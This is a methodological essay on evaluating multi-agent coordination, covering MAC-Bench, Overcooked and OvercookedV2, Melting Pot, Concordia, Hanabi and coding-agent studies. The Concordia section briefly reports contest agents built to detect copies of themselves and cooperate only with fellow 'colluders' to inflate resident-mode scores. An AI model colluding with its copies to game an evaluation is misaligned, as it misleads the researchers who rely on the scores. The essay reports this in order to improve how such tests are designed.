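The data do not show whether Meta-Team was better at all. Each system attempted each task once. With DeepSeek-Flash, Meta-Team did better than the single agent on 15 tasks, worse on 13 and the same on 20. Its average score was 2.00 points higher, with a 95% interval from −6.14 to 10.05, so the results are compatible with a sizeable advantage, no advantage or a disadvantage. The 4.89-point gap with GPT-6 Luna would also be inconclusive if the results with that model varied as much. Meta-Team had also adapted its teams on separate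 practice tasks before the test, which may account for some of its lead.

The number of solved tasks is even less informative. No system solved more than 3 of 48 (6.25%), and the order of the single agent and Meta-Team reversed when the model changed. This is a problem for a test of coordination, because the number of solved tasks is the measure that depends most on coordination. A system can earn progress by completing separate goals, but solving the whole task requires all the parts to agree.

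Such a low ceiling doesn't show that the agents cannot coordinate. Between 34 and 44 of each system's 48 attempts ended because they used up their text allowance, and Chen and colleagues had turned off the models' extended reasoning. Many systems may have reached this limit before combining their results. Faulty tasks can also keep scores low. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that, after 28 of its tasks were repaired, several that no model had solved became solvable. Eight tasks had provided too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish reliably, and another had specified one database language while its tests required a different one. MAC-Bench's reference solutions make such errors less likely, but they do not show that an agent could finish within its allowance.

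The definition of coordination also matters. A single agent working on the housing task still has to keep flats, fees and appointments consistent, so it faces the same dependencies as a team. Its high score is not a problem for MAC-Bench if the construct is the ability to manage work with many dependencies. But if the construct is collaboration between agents, researchers have to examine the exchanges between them. In one MAC-Bench task, a team called AOrchestra allocated market pitches and arranged 48 inspections, 39 of which disagreed with the allocations. This mismatch is much more direct evidence of poor coordination than the team's overall score.

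Designers can make teamwork necessary by giving agents different information or different powers. In some τ²-bench tasks, the agent has to guide a simulated customer who controls the phone that needs fixing. Sierra's *benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios* reports that success fell by up to 25 percentage points when agents had to work with a user instead of alone. The ability to solve the problem alone therefore isn't enough for a high score. But some of the drop may come from the simulated customer's mistakes rather than the agent's difficulty in working with a customer.

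### Shortcuts that agents may not take

A deprived agent's success proves that a shortcut exists, but other agents may not use it. Normal agents on 2s3z could win by watching the enemy closely, even though a memorised plan would have worked as well, and researchers can't tell which from the win rate alone. They could instead take trained agents and replace their observations with ones from the same moment in a different battle. If the agents keep winning, they are probably ignoring what they see. If they start to lose, they use their observations. Blanking out the observations would be a worse test, because agents may fail just because they never saw such an input in training.

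Failure by a deprived agent is weaker evidence than success, because the training may have missed a plan that works. Open-loop MAPPO agents learned nothing on 2c_vs_64zg, which taken alone would have suggested that the map requires observations, but open-loop QMIX agents did well on it. A working open-loop plan could also exist for the four maps where both methods failed.

Each deprived agent also tests only one shortcut. Suppose researchers fix the delegation task so that half the partners are unreliable and agents without any information earn nothing. If the unreliable partners charge lower prices, an agent could avoid them by always choosing the more expensive offer, without consulting a record. Testing an agent that sees only the prices would reveal this shortcut, but the researchers would have to suspect the prices before they thought to build one.

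## Finding out why agents fail

A low score can mislead as much as a high one. Suppose an agent in the delegation task has access to every partner's record but earns nothing because it never delegates. It may distrust its partners, or it may have misunderstood the rules or the records. Researchers can list the possible causes and the results they would expect from each, as they would for a high score, and then change one cause at a time. If the agent starts delegating once the records are in plain sentences, its earlier score was poor evidence of distrust. If it still doesn't delegate, the format is a less likely cause, though the new format may have been just as confusing.

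*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Overcooked, a cooking game researchers often use to test whether agents can coordinate with unfamiliar partners.

### Three reasons to fail with a stranger

In Overcooked, two agents share a small kitchen on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. Both agents can see the whole kitchen. The five standard kitchens pose different problems. In Coordination Ring, for example, the only free floor is a single loop, so agents going in opposite directions block each other. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates the agents, and one has to pass ingredients and plates to the other.

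Researchers usually train several agents separately, each with copies of itself, and then compare self-play with cross-play. In Coordination Ring, the agents that Gessler and colleagues trained averaged 214 points in self-play and 96 in cross-play. The gap of 118 points looks like an inability to coordinate with strangers, but it has at least three possible causes:

- Weak training: some of the agents never learned to play well.
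- Unfamiliar states: a stranger's movements or timing put the agent in a situation that it never met in training, and it gets stuck, even though nothing about the stranger's approach conflicts with its own.
- Incompatible conventions: each agent relies on an arbitrary arrangement, such as always walking clockwise, and the arrangements conflict.

Gessler and colleagues count only the third as a true coordination challenge.

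Weak training is the easiest to check, because it also lowers self-play scores. In Forced Coordination, the ten agents could clearly cook, since they averaged 199 points in self-play with a standard deviation of only 1, yet some pairs of strangers failed to deliver a single soup. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) discarded 11 of their 22 versions of a training program because agents from those versions did badly even in self-play. In one version that they kept, three of the eight agents were still noticeably weaker. If all eight had played one another, 18 of the 28 pairs would have included a weak agent.

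A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores can also be a sign of weak training. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, report that agents trained with a method called MEP scored 38 in self-play and 43 in cross-play in Forced Coordination. These agents did as well with unfamiliar partners as with copies of themselves, but delivered only about two soups with either.

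### The Button Game

Gessler and colleagues designed the Button Game to show that agents can fail with strangers even when the task requires no prior agreement. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice presses one of N buttons, numbered from 0. Button a lights bulb 2a if the pet is a cat and bulb 2a + 1 if it is a dog. An even-numbered bulb therefore always means a cat, whichever button Alice presses, so Bob can guess correctly without having agreed on anything with her. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one.

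Ten pairs that trained separately all succeeded in self-play, but many failed in cross-play. If Alice always presses button 3, her Bob only sees bulbs 6 and 7. When a different Alice presses button 0, he sees bulb 0 or 1, which he has learned nothing about. Gessler and colleagues trained a Bob with an Alice that pressed buttons at random, and he guessed correctly with all the other Alices too. They had not changed the other Alices' habits, so incompatible conventions could not have caused the failures.

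The Button Game is a variation on an earlier game in which conventions do conflict. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which Alice can turn a light on or off, and neither signal has a built-in meaning. One pair may use "on" for a cat while another uses it for a dog. Each pair scores 10 in self-play, but if they swap partners, every guess is wrong and they score −10. Both Bobs have seen both signals many times, so more familiarity would not help. Alice can instead give up 3 points to show Bob the pet, in which case a pair of strangers scores 7 every time.

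### Adding unfamiliar starting states

Gessler and colleagues then tested whether unfamiliar states were the problem in Overcooked itself. They trained ten agents as follows:

1. Have the agents play in every possible pairing.
2. Save every tenth state of these games in a common pool. A state records where the agents and objects are.
3. Train each agent with copies of itself, starting every game from a random state in the pool.
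4. Repeat the process with the updated agents, for ten rounds in all.

The total amount of training was the same as for ordinary agents, and no agent ever trained with a stranger. If unfamiliar states had caused the gap, it should shrink. If the agents had incompatible conventions, they should still get in each other's way. The average scores were:

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Ordinary cross-play | Gap | Self-play, added states | Cross-play, added states | Gap | Share of gap closed |
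|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 | – |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 | – |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 | 40% |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 | 87% |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 | 58% |

The share closed in Coordination Ring, for example, is (118 − 71)/118, or about 40%.

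Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the gap came from unfamiliar states, and that Overcooked is therefore not a suitable test of coordination with strangers. In Coordination Ring, however, more than half of the gap remained. One reason is that self-play also improved there, from 214 to 269, as some agents found more efficient strategies. Cross-play rose from 118 points below the original self-play score to 16 below it, but was still 71 points below the new one. Conflicting directions around the loop or states that the pool did not cover could explain the remaining gap.

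The percentages are also less certain than they look. Ten agents produce 90 cross-play scores, but these are not independent because each agent contributes to 18 of them. Forkel and colleagues recommend using each agent in only one pair, which would leave five pairs here. On that cautious basis, the standard error of the ordinary cross-play score in Coordination Ring is about 32 points, compared with 8 if all 90 scores were independent. The improvement of 102 points in that kitchen is then about 2.6 standard errors. Forced Coordination has the largest share closed, but its improvement of 55 points is the least certain, at only about 1.7 standard errors.

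### Whether the pool carried partners' habits

Gessler and colleagues argue that their agents could not have formed shared conventions, because different agents never trained together. But all ten agents drew their starting states from the same pool, and those states may reflect how the agents played. Suppose seven of the ten walk clockwise around Coordination Ring. Many of the saved states then show agents partway through a clockwise lap, where continuing clockwise is the easiest way to finish. Some of the other three may switch, which adds more clockwise states to the next pool. After ten rounds, all ten agents could share a convention. Their cross-play scores would improve without the agents becoming any better at playing with a partner from outside the group.

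Researchers could test this by training two groups of ten agents with separate pools and pairing agents across the groups. These pairs should do as well as pairs from the same group if familiarity with more states explains the improvement, and worse if the agents in each group have picked up shared habits.

Some indirect evidence suggests that agents can improve without such traces. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents only with copies of themselves, but in a huge variety of randomly generated kitchens and from random starting positions. In a later comparison by Kang and colleagues, agents trained this way scored 175 in cross-play in Coordination Ring, while ordinary agents scored 41. The scores were 81 and 10 in Forced Coordination, and 52 and 32 in Counter Circuit. So varied experience without other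 agents' habits seems to help a lot in two of the kitchens but not very much in the third.

Even this method does not fully exclude shared habits, since agents that train separately may all learn to walk clockwise. Jha and colleagues raised this possibility and checked it by pairing their agents with agents trained by other methods. Their agents did about as well in these pairings as agents that had trained with a variety of partners, which makes a single shared habit a less likely explanation.

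Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025) found in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* that agents struggle when both the partner and the kitchen are new. Jha and colleagues object that the project's method for generating kitchens did not exclude ones where the task is impossible. When an agent fails, researchers should therefore consider whether the task was impossible, along with the other rival causes.

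### A change that affects two causes

The size of the gap also depends on how researchers train the agents. With ordinary self-play, Kang and colleagues found gaps of 246 points in Coordination Ring, 190 in Forced Coordination and 66 in Cramped Room. Gessler and colleagues had found almost no gap in Cramped Room. Part of the difference may come from the software, since *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) reports that versions of Overcooked vary greatly in difficulty. Another likely reason is the entropy bonus, an extra training reward for varied choices, which Gessler and colleagues set four times as high as Kang and colleagues did.

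Forkel and colleagues found that a high enough entropy bonus brings self-play and cross-play scores close together in Overcooked, without added starting states. This does not show which suspected cause was responsible, because the bonus affects two of them. Agents that act more randomly encounter more states and have a harder time settling on arbitrary conventions. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints, a higher bonus raised the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45 out of 25 and left self-play almost unchanged. In Yokai, another card game, the gap closed only when the bonus was so high that the agents could no longer learn effectively.

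Whether Overcooked is unsuitable depends on what coordination with strangers includes. If it means dealing with conflicting conventions, a high cross-play score in Overcooked is weak evidence of it. Ordinary agents in the main experiment already had almost no gap in two kitchens, and added states nearly eliminated it in a third. Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit may still partly test this ability, so calling them unsuitable is too strong. But if coordination with strangers also includes responding sensibly when a partner does something unexpected, coping with unfamiliar states is part of the construct. Gessler and colleagues come close to accepting this when they say Overcooked was a challenging test of play with partners who vary widely in skill and strategy.

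### Hidden recipes in OvercookedV2

Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 to make conventions matter more. Each agent sees only the squares near it (two in every direction in their experiments). The kitchen has several ingredients, and the game picks a recipe at random and displays it only to nearby agents. In the main experiments, it picked a new recipe after every delivery, and the agents started in random positions. As in SMACv2, the randomness keeps agents from relying on a memorised plan. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, so an agent that ignores its partner and alternates between two recipes scores zero on average.

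Hiding information does not guarantee that agents need it. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, found that success on popular cooperative benchmarks rarely requires agents to infer what they cannot see and coordinate on that basis. OvercookedV2 therefore has three types of kitchen in which one agent knows the recipe and the other needs to find it out:

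- In Grounded Coordination, the agent that knows the recipe can invent a signal, such as leaving an ingredient on a counter, or pay to press a button that displays the recipe.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no button, but the agents learn whether each delivery was correct, so strangers can work out a code as they play.
- In Demo Cook, there is no button or feedback. The informed agent can start cooking, and its partner has to infer the recipe from the ingredient it uses.

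Each type comes in a simple and a more complex version, and *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) has since used OvercookedV2 to test language-model agents that write code. Gessler and colleagues repeated the experiment with added starting states in all six kitchens:

| Kitchen | Ordinary cross-play | Cross-play, added states | Ordinary gap | Gap, added states | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
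| Grounded Coordination Simple | −55 | −17 | 210 | 176 | 16% |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | −12 | −16 | 175 | 183 | −5% |
| Test-Time Simple | −81 | −55 | 220 | 230 | −5% |
| Test-Time Wide | −30 | −12 | 220 | 142 | 35% |
| Demo Cook Simple | 36 | 112 | 138 | 54 | 61% |
| Demo Cook Wide | 40 | 60 | 140 | 138 | 1% |

In four of the six kitchens, adding states closed at most 16% of the gap between self-play and cross-play scores. The 35% for Test-Time Wide is misleading because most of it came from self-play scores falling from 194 to 137. In the first four kitchens, cross-play scores stayed below zero, so a pair that did nothing would have scored higher. Familiarity with the states is therefore not enough for agents to play well with new partners in most of OvercookedV2.

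Incompatible conventions may not explain the rest, because the intervention may have been weaker in OvercookedV2 than in the original game. These agents have a memory, and a saved state records where everything is but not what an agent has seen. An agent that starts from a saved state begins with a blank memory, so it may still be unprepared for the history it would have had playing with a stranger.

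There is more direct evidence that conventions are at fault. When Gessler and colleagues watched the games, they saw agents signal the recipe to their own copies by placing an ingredient on the middle counter. With strangers, agents often stopped working or kept delivering the wrong dish. The researchers also tried Other-Play, a training method that makes such codes harder to learn by shuffling how the ingredients appear to each agent separately. Cross-play scores rose from −55 to 4 in Grounded Coordination Simple and from −81 to −3 in Test-Time Simple. We would expect this rise if conflicting codes had caused many of the wrong deliveries. But an idle pair would also score near zero, so Other-Play did not teach the agents to communicate effectively with strangers.

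The exception is Demo Cook Simple, where added starting states raised cross-play from 36 to 112, while Other-Play raised it only to 47. The added states closed 61% of the gap, slightly more than in Counter Circuit, so by the standard that Gessler and colleagues applied to the original game, this kitchen is also a doubtful test of conventions. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses it as its only OvercookedV2 kitchen, to test whether agents can infer a recipe from a partner's behaviour. The study also centres the view on one agent to help agents generalise, which may itself make unfamiliar positions easier to handle. To show that a higher score in this kitchen comes from better inference, researchers would need to compare the new agents with agents that had the same view and trained on added starting states.

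## Choosing the other agents in the simulation

The unfamiliar partners in the Overcooked experiments were all trained with the same method as the agents they played with. If the partners had been people, language models or simple programs, the same agents would have earned different scores and might have ranked differently. Partners are part of the test, so researchers have to justify their choice of partners as well as the rules and the scoring.

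### Ability as a weighted sum

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Instrumental Properties of Social Testbeds*, use a formula that makes this dependence explicit. In slightly simplified notation, an agent's social ability is

Υ = Σₑ w₁(e) Σᵢ w₂(i, e) Σₗ w₃(l) Rᵢ(e, l).

Here e is an environment, i is a position in it, and l is a line-up, the list of agents that fill the positions. To score a focal agent, we put it in position i and the rest of the line-up in the other positions. Rᵢ(e, l) is the focal agent's expected result, such as its average reward. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each environment, position and line-up counts. If each set of weights adds up to 1, the score is a weighted average over line-ups, then positions, then environments.

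The position an agent plays can affect what a test measures as much as its partners do. In the investment game, a score that weights the trustor and trustee positions equally mixes trust with trustworthiness, so a trust score should count only the agent's play as trustor.

Every test has partner weights, whether or not its designers chose them. A test that uses only self-play gives copies of the focal agent a weight of 1 and all other partners a weight of 0.

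Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo want a test's environments and partners to cover the whole ability (generality) and nothing else (specificity). Generality guards against what Messick calls construct underrepresentation, and specificity guards against construct-irrelevant variance. A test with too few kinds of partner can reward an agent that has specialised in them. They therefore recommend a mixture of random agents, agents with fixed policies, agents that learn, and people. Researchers cannot include every possible agent, and nobody knows how to weight such a set. Researchers can instead pick representative kinds and limit their claim to those.

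The two demands can conflict. A partner that acts at random adds variety, but the focal agent gains little from trying to work out its intentions, so results with that partner mostly reflect other skills. Partners that are far too strong or too weak are also uninformative, because the focal agent's actions hardly affect the result.

### How partner weights can reverse a ranking

Consider again the delegation task in which an agent gains 5 tokens if its partner delivers and loses 5 if it doesn't. Agent A delegates to everybody. Agent B starts each partner on a small trial job, which reduces its gain with a reliable partner to 3 tokens and its loss with an unreliable one to 1. There is one environment and one position, so only the partner weights matter. If reliable partners have weight w, the scores are

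A = 5w − 5(1 − w) = 10w − 5

B = 3w − (1 − w) = 4w − 1.

| Weight on reliable partners | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The two agents swap ranks at w = 2/3, although neither has changed its behaviour. Readers can't see this if researchers publish only the average. Publishing the results for each kind of partner lets readers apply weights that suit their own purpose and see how much the weights would have to change to alter the ranking.

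### Melting Pot and Concordia

Leibo and colleagues' Melting Pot made fixed, held-out partners a standard choice for testing agents trained by reinforcement learning. Its successor, *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), defines two ways of mixing the agents being tested, called focal agents, with the designers' bots. In resident mode, the focal agents are the majority, and the test is usually whether their way of cooperating still works when a few unfamiliar players are present. In visitor mode, the bots are the majority, and the test is often whether a newcomer can notice and follow the local conventions. Both modes are scored by the average reward per focal agent. A high score in resident mode is therefore mainly evidence about a group, while a high score in visitor mode is closer to evidence of what most people would mean by getting on with strangers.

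Other agents can also determine the scoring scale. According to *Beyond the high score* (2025), an analysis of a Melting Pot contest, a score of 1 meant matching the best baseline agent and 0 meant matching the worst. A weaker set of baselines would have made every entry look better. The analysis also estimated a profile of separate cooperative abilities for each entry, which keeps some information that a single total loses.

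*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) applied the same design to language models. Concordia is a text-based simulator in which a game master decides what happens when the characters act. In a 2024 contest, 25 teams submitted agents for five kinds of situation, including haggling over fruit and organising a strike. The organisers wrote background characters with recognisable habits, such as naive altruism, stubbornness or cooperating only with those who cooperate, and kept the characters for the final evaluation secret. All entries ran on the same small language model, Gemma 2, so differences between models did not affect the ranking, but the results may not hold for other models.

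The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Several teams reported that their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, which suggests that the teams had fitted their agents to those scenarios. The final evaluation changed the settings as well as the characters, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from unfamiliar partners.

A focal agent could also earn a good resident score by cooperating only with copies of itself, because they made up most of its partners in resident mode. One team built an agent that tried to detect its copies and cooperate with them, and another team's agent switched strategy depending on whether it had found fellow "colluders". These entries came 20th and 23rd of 26, but a stronger model might make the approach work. Reporting resident and visitor scores separately would help to identify such agents.

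The contest's rankings also changed when the other agents changed. In the first stage, with the organisers' characters, an entry called in2ai_megamind came first by Elo rating, the system that chess federations use, and taehun_cgcal came fourth. When the five best entries and a baseline agent then played one another, taehun_cgcal came first and in2ai_megamind came last, behind the baseline, which had been 16th in the first stage.

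Some of this may be noise. The first-stage gap between the two entries was 24 points, so on the usual Elo scale the higher-rated one would win about 53% of the time. The 128-point gap in the final corresponds to about 68%. Smith and colleagues also recalculated the rankings with other methods. Three voting methods moved in2ai_megamind up to fourth in the final, but all of them kept taehun_cgcal first. In the first stage, the alternatives put taehun_cgcal anywhere from second to thirteenth. So its win in the final is fairly secure, but its first-stage rank depended heavily on the ranking method.

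### What each kind of partner can support

| Partners | What a high score supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the focal agent | The agent can do the task when its partner has the same habits | Whether it can work with anybody else |
| Separate runs of one method | The method does not produce habits that clash from run to run | Whether all the runs share an unusual habit |
| Different language models | These models are compatible | Whether they rely on conventions from similar training text |
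| Fixed held-out population | The agent copes with the kinds of behaviour the designers included | Whether partners outside the test behave in those ways |
| Bots trained on human play | The agent fits in with the way people usually play | Whether people would react to the agent as the bots do |
| People | The agent works with people like the participants, on this task | Other people and other tasks |

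Human partners are the right choice for testing a claim about people, but they make tests slow and expensive. Some projects use them anyway, such as the *GLEE Competition at IAB@NeurIPS 2026*, where agents bargain, negotiate and persuade in live games against other agents and human players.

People are not the best choice for every claim. A company that wants to know whether its purchasing agent can deal with other companies' agents should test it with those agents.

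### Four kinds of partner in Hanabi

The card game Hanabi shows how much these choices matter. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and use a limited number of hints to help each other play cards in the right order. The maximum score is 25. Experienced players often agree beforehand on what hints mean, and the H-group conventions are one widely used set of rules for this.

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* tested several methods by pairing their agents with copies of themselves, agents from separate runs, and two kinds of human-like bot. One kind learned from a collection of more than 147,000 games between people. The other is the Will-Hanabi bot, which the Hanabi community wrote to follow the H-group conventions.

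| Method | Copies | Separate runs | Bots trained on human games | Convention-following bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| The same with a high entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |

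As in the earlier Hanabi experiment, a high entropy bonus, which rewards agents for varying their choices, led agents to play nearly as well with partners from separate training runs as with copies of themselves. It did not help them play better with bots trained on human games. The separately trained agents had apparently settled on ways of playing that were compatible with each other but unlike the way people play. A researcher who had tested only the first two kinds of partner would have concluded that the coordination problem was solved.

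Claude Fable 5.1, a language model from Anthropic, wrote a program that did worse than the first three methods when each played with copies of itself. But the program lost only about one point when a bot trained on human games replaced the copy as its partner, while the high-entropy agents lost almost 13. With the convention-following bot, the program scored more than three times as much as the high-entropy agents.

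Results also depend on which of the two human-like partners is used. Off-belief learning, which trains agents not to read private meanings into a partner's moves, did as well as Fable's program with the bots trained on human games, but almost ten points worse with the convention-following bot. The claim that an agent "plays well with human-like partners" is therefore too vague. The bots trained on human games represent an average of many players, while the convention-following bot represents one community's rules.

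Both are still stand-ins for people. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), which introduced the bots trained on human games, acknowledges that ultimately validating them requires games between people and AI agents. These bots learned how people respond to other people, so they may respond unrealistically when an agent makes a move no person would make.

When the researchers gave Fable a written description of the conventions, it wrote a new program that scored 20.25 with the convention-following bot, close to the bot's 21.05 with a copy of itself. This is evidence of a different ability, following an agreed set of rules. The description did not help with the bots trained on human games. The researchers then trained a neural network by self-play while rewarding it for choosing the same moves as Fable's program. The network scored 24.31 with copies of itself, 23.98 with networks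 from separate training runs, 20.98 with the bots trained on human games and 21.69 with the convention-following bot. An agent can therefore do well with one kind of partner without giving up performance with another.

### Programs written for unknown partners

The coding-agent study used three games, including Hanabi. The researchers gave each language model standard programming tools and asked it to write a program that would cooperate well with independently written partners. Each model did six runs with differently worded instructions, and each run started in a new workspace and lasted up to two hours. The model had a description of the game and could watch its program play with a copy of that program, but it had no internet access and could not see the simulator's code or the work of other runs. The finished program then played without help from the model. Every pairing of programs played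 1,024 games.

In OvercookedV2, the version of Overcooked with hidden recipes, agents from earlier methods had often scored below zero with strangers. The programs did far better:

| Kitchen | Best earlier method, separate runs | GPT-6 Astra, copies | GPT-6 Astra, separate runs | Claude Fable 5.1, copies | Claude Fable 5.1, separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 112 | 198 | 191 | 200 | 196 |
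| Demo Cook Wide | 62 | 213 | 211 | 212 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 46 | 138 | 137 | 134 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 83 | 152 | 150 | 158 | 130 |
| Test-Time Simple | 7 | 161 | 155 | 174 | 172 |
| Test-Time Wide | 23 | 214 | 177 | 231 | 218 |

The last two kitchens require partners to work out a code as they play. In one of Fable's programs, the cook assigns probabilities to 17 explanations of its partner's movements, including that they mean nothing, and updates the probabilities as deliveries succeed or fail. A program by GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, records which dish each of its signals led the cook to start and reuses the signals that worked. Neither program needs to start with the right convention.

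The results were similar in Yokai, where players move cards with hidden colours to bring matching ones together. In the nine-card version where players must remember what they have seen, the best earlier method scored 0.3 when programs from separate runs played together, while Fable scored 6.9 and Astra 6.5. Pairs of people averaged 5.7 over 25 games. These scores show that the programs play well with one another, but they don't show whether the programs would play well with people.

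Programs written by different models also worked well together. In every OvercookedV2 kitchen and every version of Yokai, they scored higher than the best earlier method did when agents from its separate runs were paired. Weaker models did much worse. For example, when programs from separate runs of GPT-5.6 Luna were paired, they scored only 8 and 4 in the two Test-Time kitchens.

The instructions also affected the results. When the researchers asked for the highest self-play score instead, the more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between their scores with copies of themselves and their scores with strangers. The main results therefore show what these models can do when told to prepare for strangers, and are weaker evidence of what they would do without that instruction. All the partners had also received the same advice to avoid private conventions, which real partners may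 not have received.

### What the models already knew

The models' training data may have included descriptions of these games, so the researchers asked four models to name and draw the six OvercookedV2 kitchens and to explain the difficulty in each. Astra named none and scored zero on the other two tasks. Two Claude models named all six, but no model drew any kitchen exactly. Astra's programs still beat every earlier method, so recall of the benchmark is unlikely to be the main reason for their success. However, a model may use information that it can't state when asked, so the probe does not rule out all influence from training.

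The researchers also designed two new kitchens, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook, which no model could have read about. When programs from separate runs were paired, Astra's scored 66 in Block Grid and 77 in Pipeline Cook, and Fable's scored 64 and 75. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 90 and 80 with copies of themselves but only 31 and 36 with strangers. In Block Grid, a test with copies would therefore rank the self-play agents clearly above the language models' programs, while a test with strangers would rank them far below.

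The Hanabi probe helps interpret Fable's score of 14.87 with the convention-following bot. All four models recalled the H-group conventions well, earning 83% to 89% of the available points, so Fable was already familiar with the bot's conventions even without being given the rules. But knowing the conventions is not enough to produce that score. GPT-5.6 Sol recalled them almost as well as Fable, yet its programs scored only 7.42 with the same bot. Supplying the written rules raised that to 18.54. The models evidently did not fully use what they knew.

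### Whether the models merely share conventions

Testing in new kitchens rules out memorised solutions but not shared habits. Separate runs of one model use the same network, and models from different companies have probably learned from much of the same text. If they all treat the left-hand counter as "first", two programs can coordinate immediately even if neither is good at working with unfamiliar partners. Cross-play would then have some of the same weakness as self-play.

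Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found evidence on both sides. They used a version of the cat-and-dog light game where showing Bob the animal deducts 5 points instead of 3, which leaves a pair of strangers with a safe score of 5. Despite the models' similar training, Gemini 3 Pro used "light on" to mean cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog. Each described its own reading as the natural or usual one.

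The same model did not always play consistently either. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it showed Bob the animal in only about 5% of games, down from about 75%. In the other games, it turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could not learn anything from the light. Changing the signals to red and blue lights, or translating the game into German, also changed how several models played, although the payoffs stayed the same.

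But in another small game, programs written by different models all matched A with 1 and C with 2 and scored almost perfectly together, although nothing in the rules favoured that pairing over its opposite. This is the kind of shared convention the objection is about. In a variant where the opposite pairing scored higher, some programs still followed alphabetical order, and scores fell.

These experiments mostly used older models, and the programs came from a single attempt with no testing. The coding-agent study found that testing and revising improved on the first attempt's average score between separate runs in all 30 comparisons. Better models also helped, since Astra beat the best earlier learning method in nine of ten environments even with a single attempt. The study did not repeat the cat-and-dog game, where Bob has no chance to learn from a mistake. Hayler and colleagues found that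 newer models are not reliably better at that game. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol shows the animal far less often than GPT-5.2.

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* accepts that shared training may help, but replies that people also rely on a shared understanding of what actions mean when they coordinate with strangers. This is a good reply if the construct is coordination with partners from a common culture. Two people who have never met can both take pointing at a pan to mean "use this one", and we would not call that cheating. The reply is weaker if the construct is coordination with any competent stranger, because all the partners in the test come from one narrow group. A claim about people also depends on whether the models share their conventions with people or only with each other.

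Of the three games, only Hanabi provides evidence on whether the programs depend on conventions peculiar to language models. Fable's programs scored about the same with bots trained on human games as with programs from its other runs, which would be surprising if they depended on such conventions. Astra's scored about 2.4 points lower with the bots and Sol's about 3.2 lower, so the result is less clear for them. In OvercookedV2 and Yokai, language models also wrote all the programs' partners, so the question remains open.

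Researchers could test this without recruiting anyone. They could give the two programmers descriptions that number the recipes in opposite orders and use unrelated names for the ingredients, flip the map for one of them, and translate between the two versions during play. Rewording the instructions, as the study did, leaves all of these cues in place. If the scores did not fall, the programs would have to be learning from each other's behaviour or using the structure of the game. If the scores fell sharply at the start of each game and then recovered, the programs would have been relying on a shared default but could adapt when it failed.

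## Ruling out wording, familiarity and misunderstanding in language-model agents

Names, labels and other cues matter even more when a language model plays a game itself, because it learns about the game from text. The model may react more to the story around the payoffs than to the payoffs. It may also recognise a famous game and repeat the textbook answer, or fail to understand the situation. Any of these could lead it to delegate a job or share its tokens without trusting anybody.

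### Same payoffs, different story

To find out whether the story matters, researchers can cross several payoff structures with several stories, so that every game appears in every story. Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, did this with three models, four games and five stories, and ran each combination 300 times. In each game, two players choose once between C (cooperate) and D (defect), without talking to each other. The model's points were:

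| Game | Both choose C | Model C, partner D | Model D, partner C | Both choose D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Snowdrift | 5 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Stag Hunt | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Prisoner's Delight | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

A player who wants points should always choose D in the Prisoner's Dilemma and always C in the Prisoner's Delight. In the other two games, the best choice depends on what the partner does.

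In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) used Lorè and Heydari's charts to estimate the cooperation rates for two of the stories, a meeting between the heads of two firms and a conversation between friends.

| Game | GPT-3.5, business | GPT-3.5, friends | GPT-4, business | GPT-4, friends | Llama 2, business | Llama 2, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
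| Prisoner's Dilemma | 9% | 32% | 0% | 99% | 3% | 91% |
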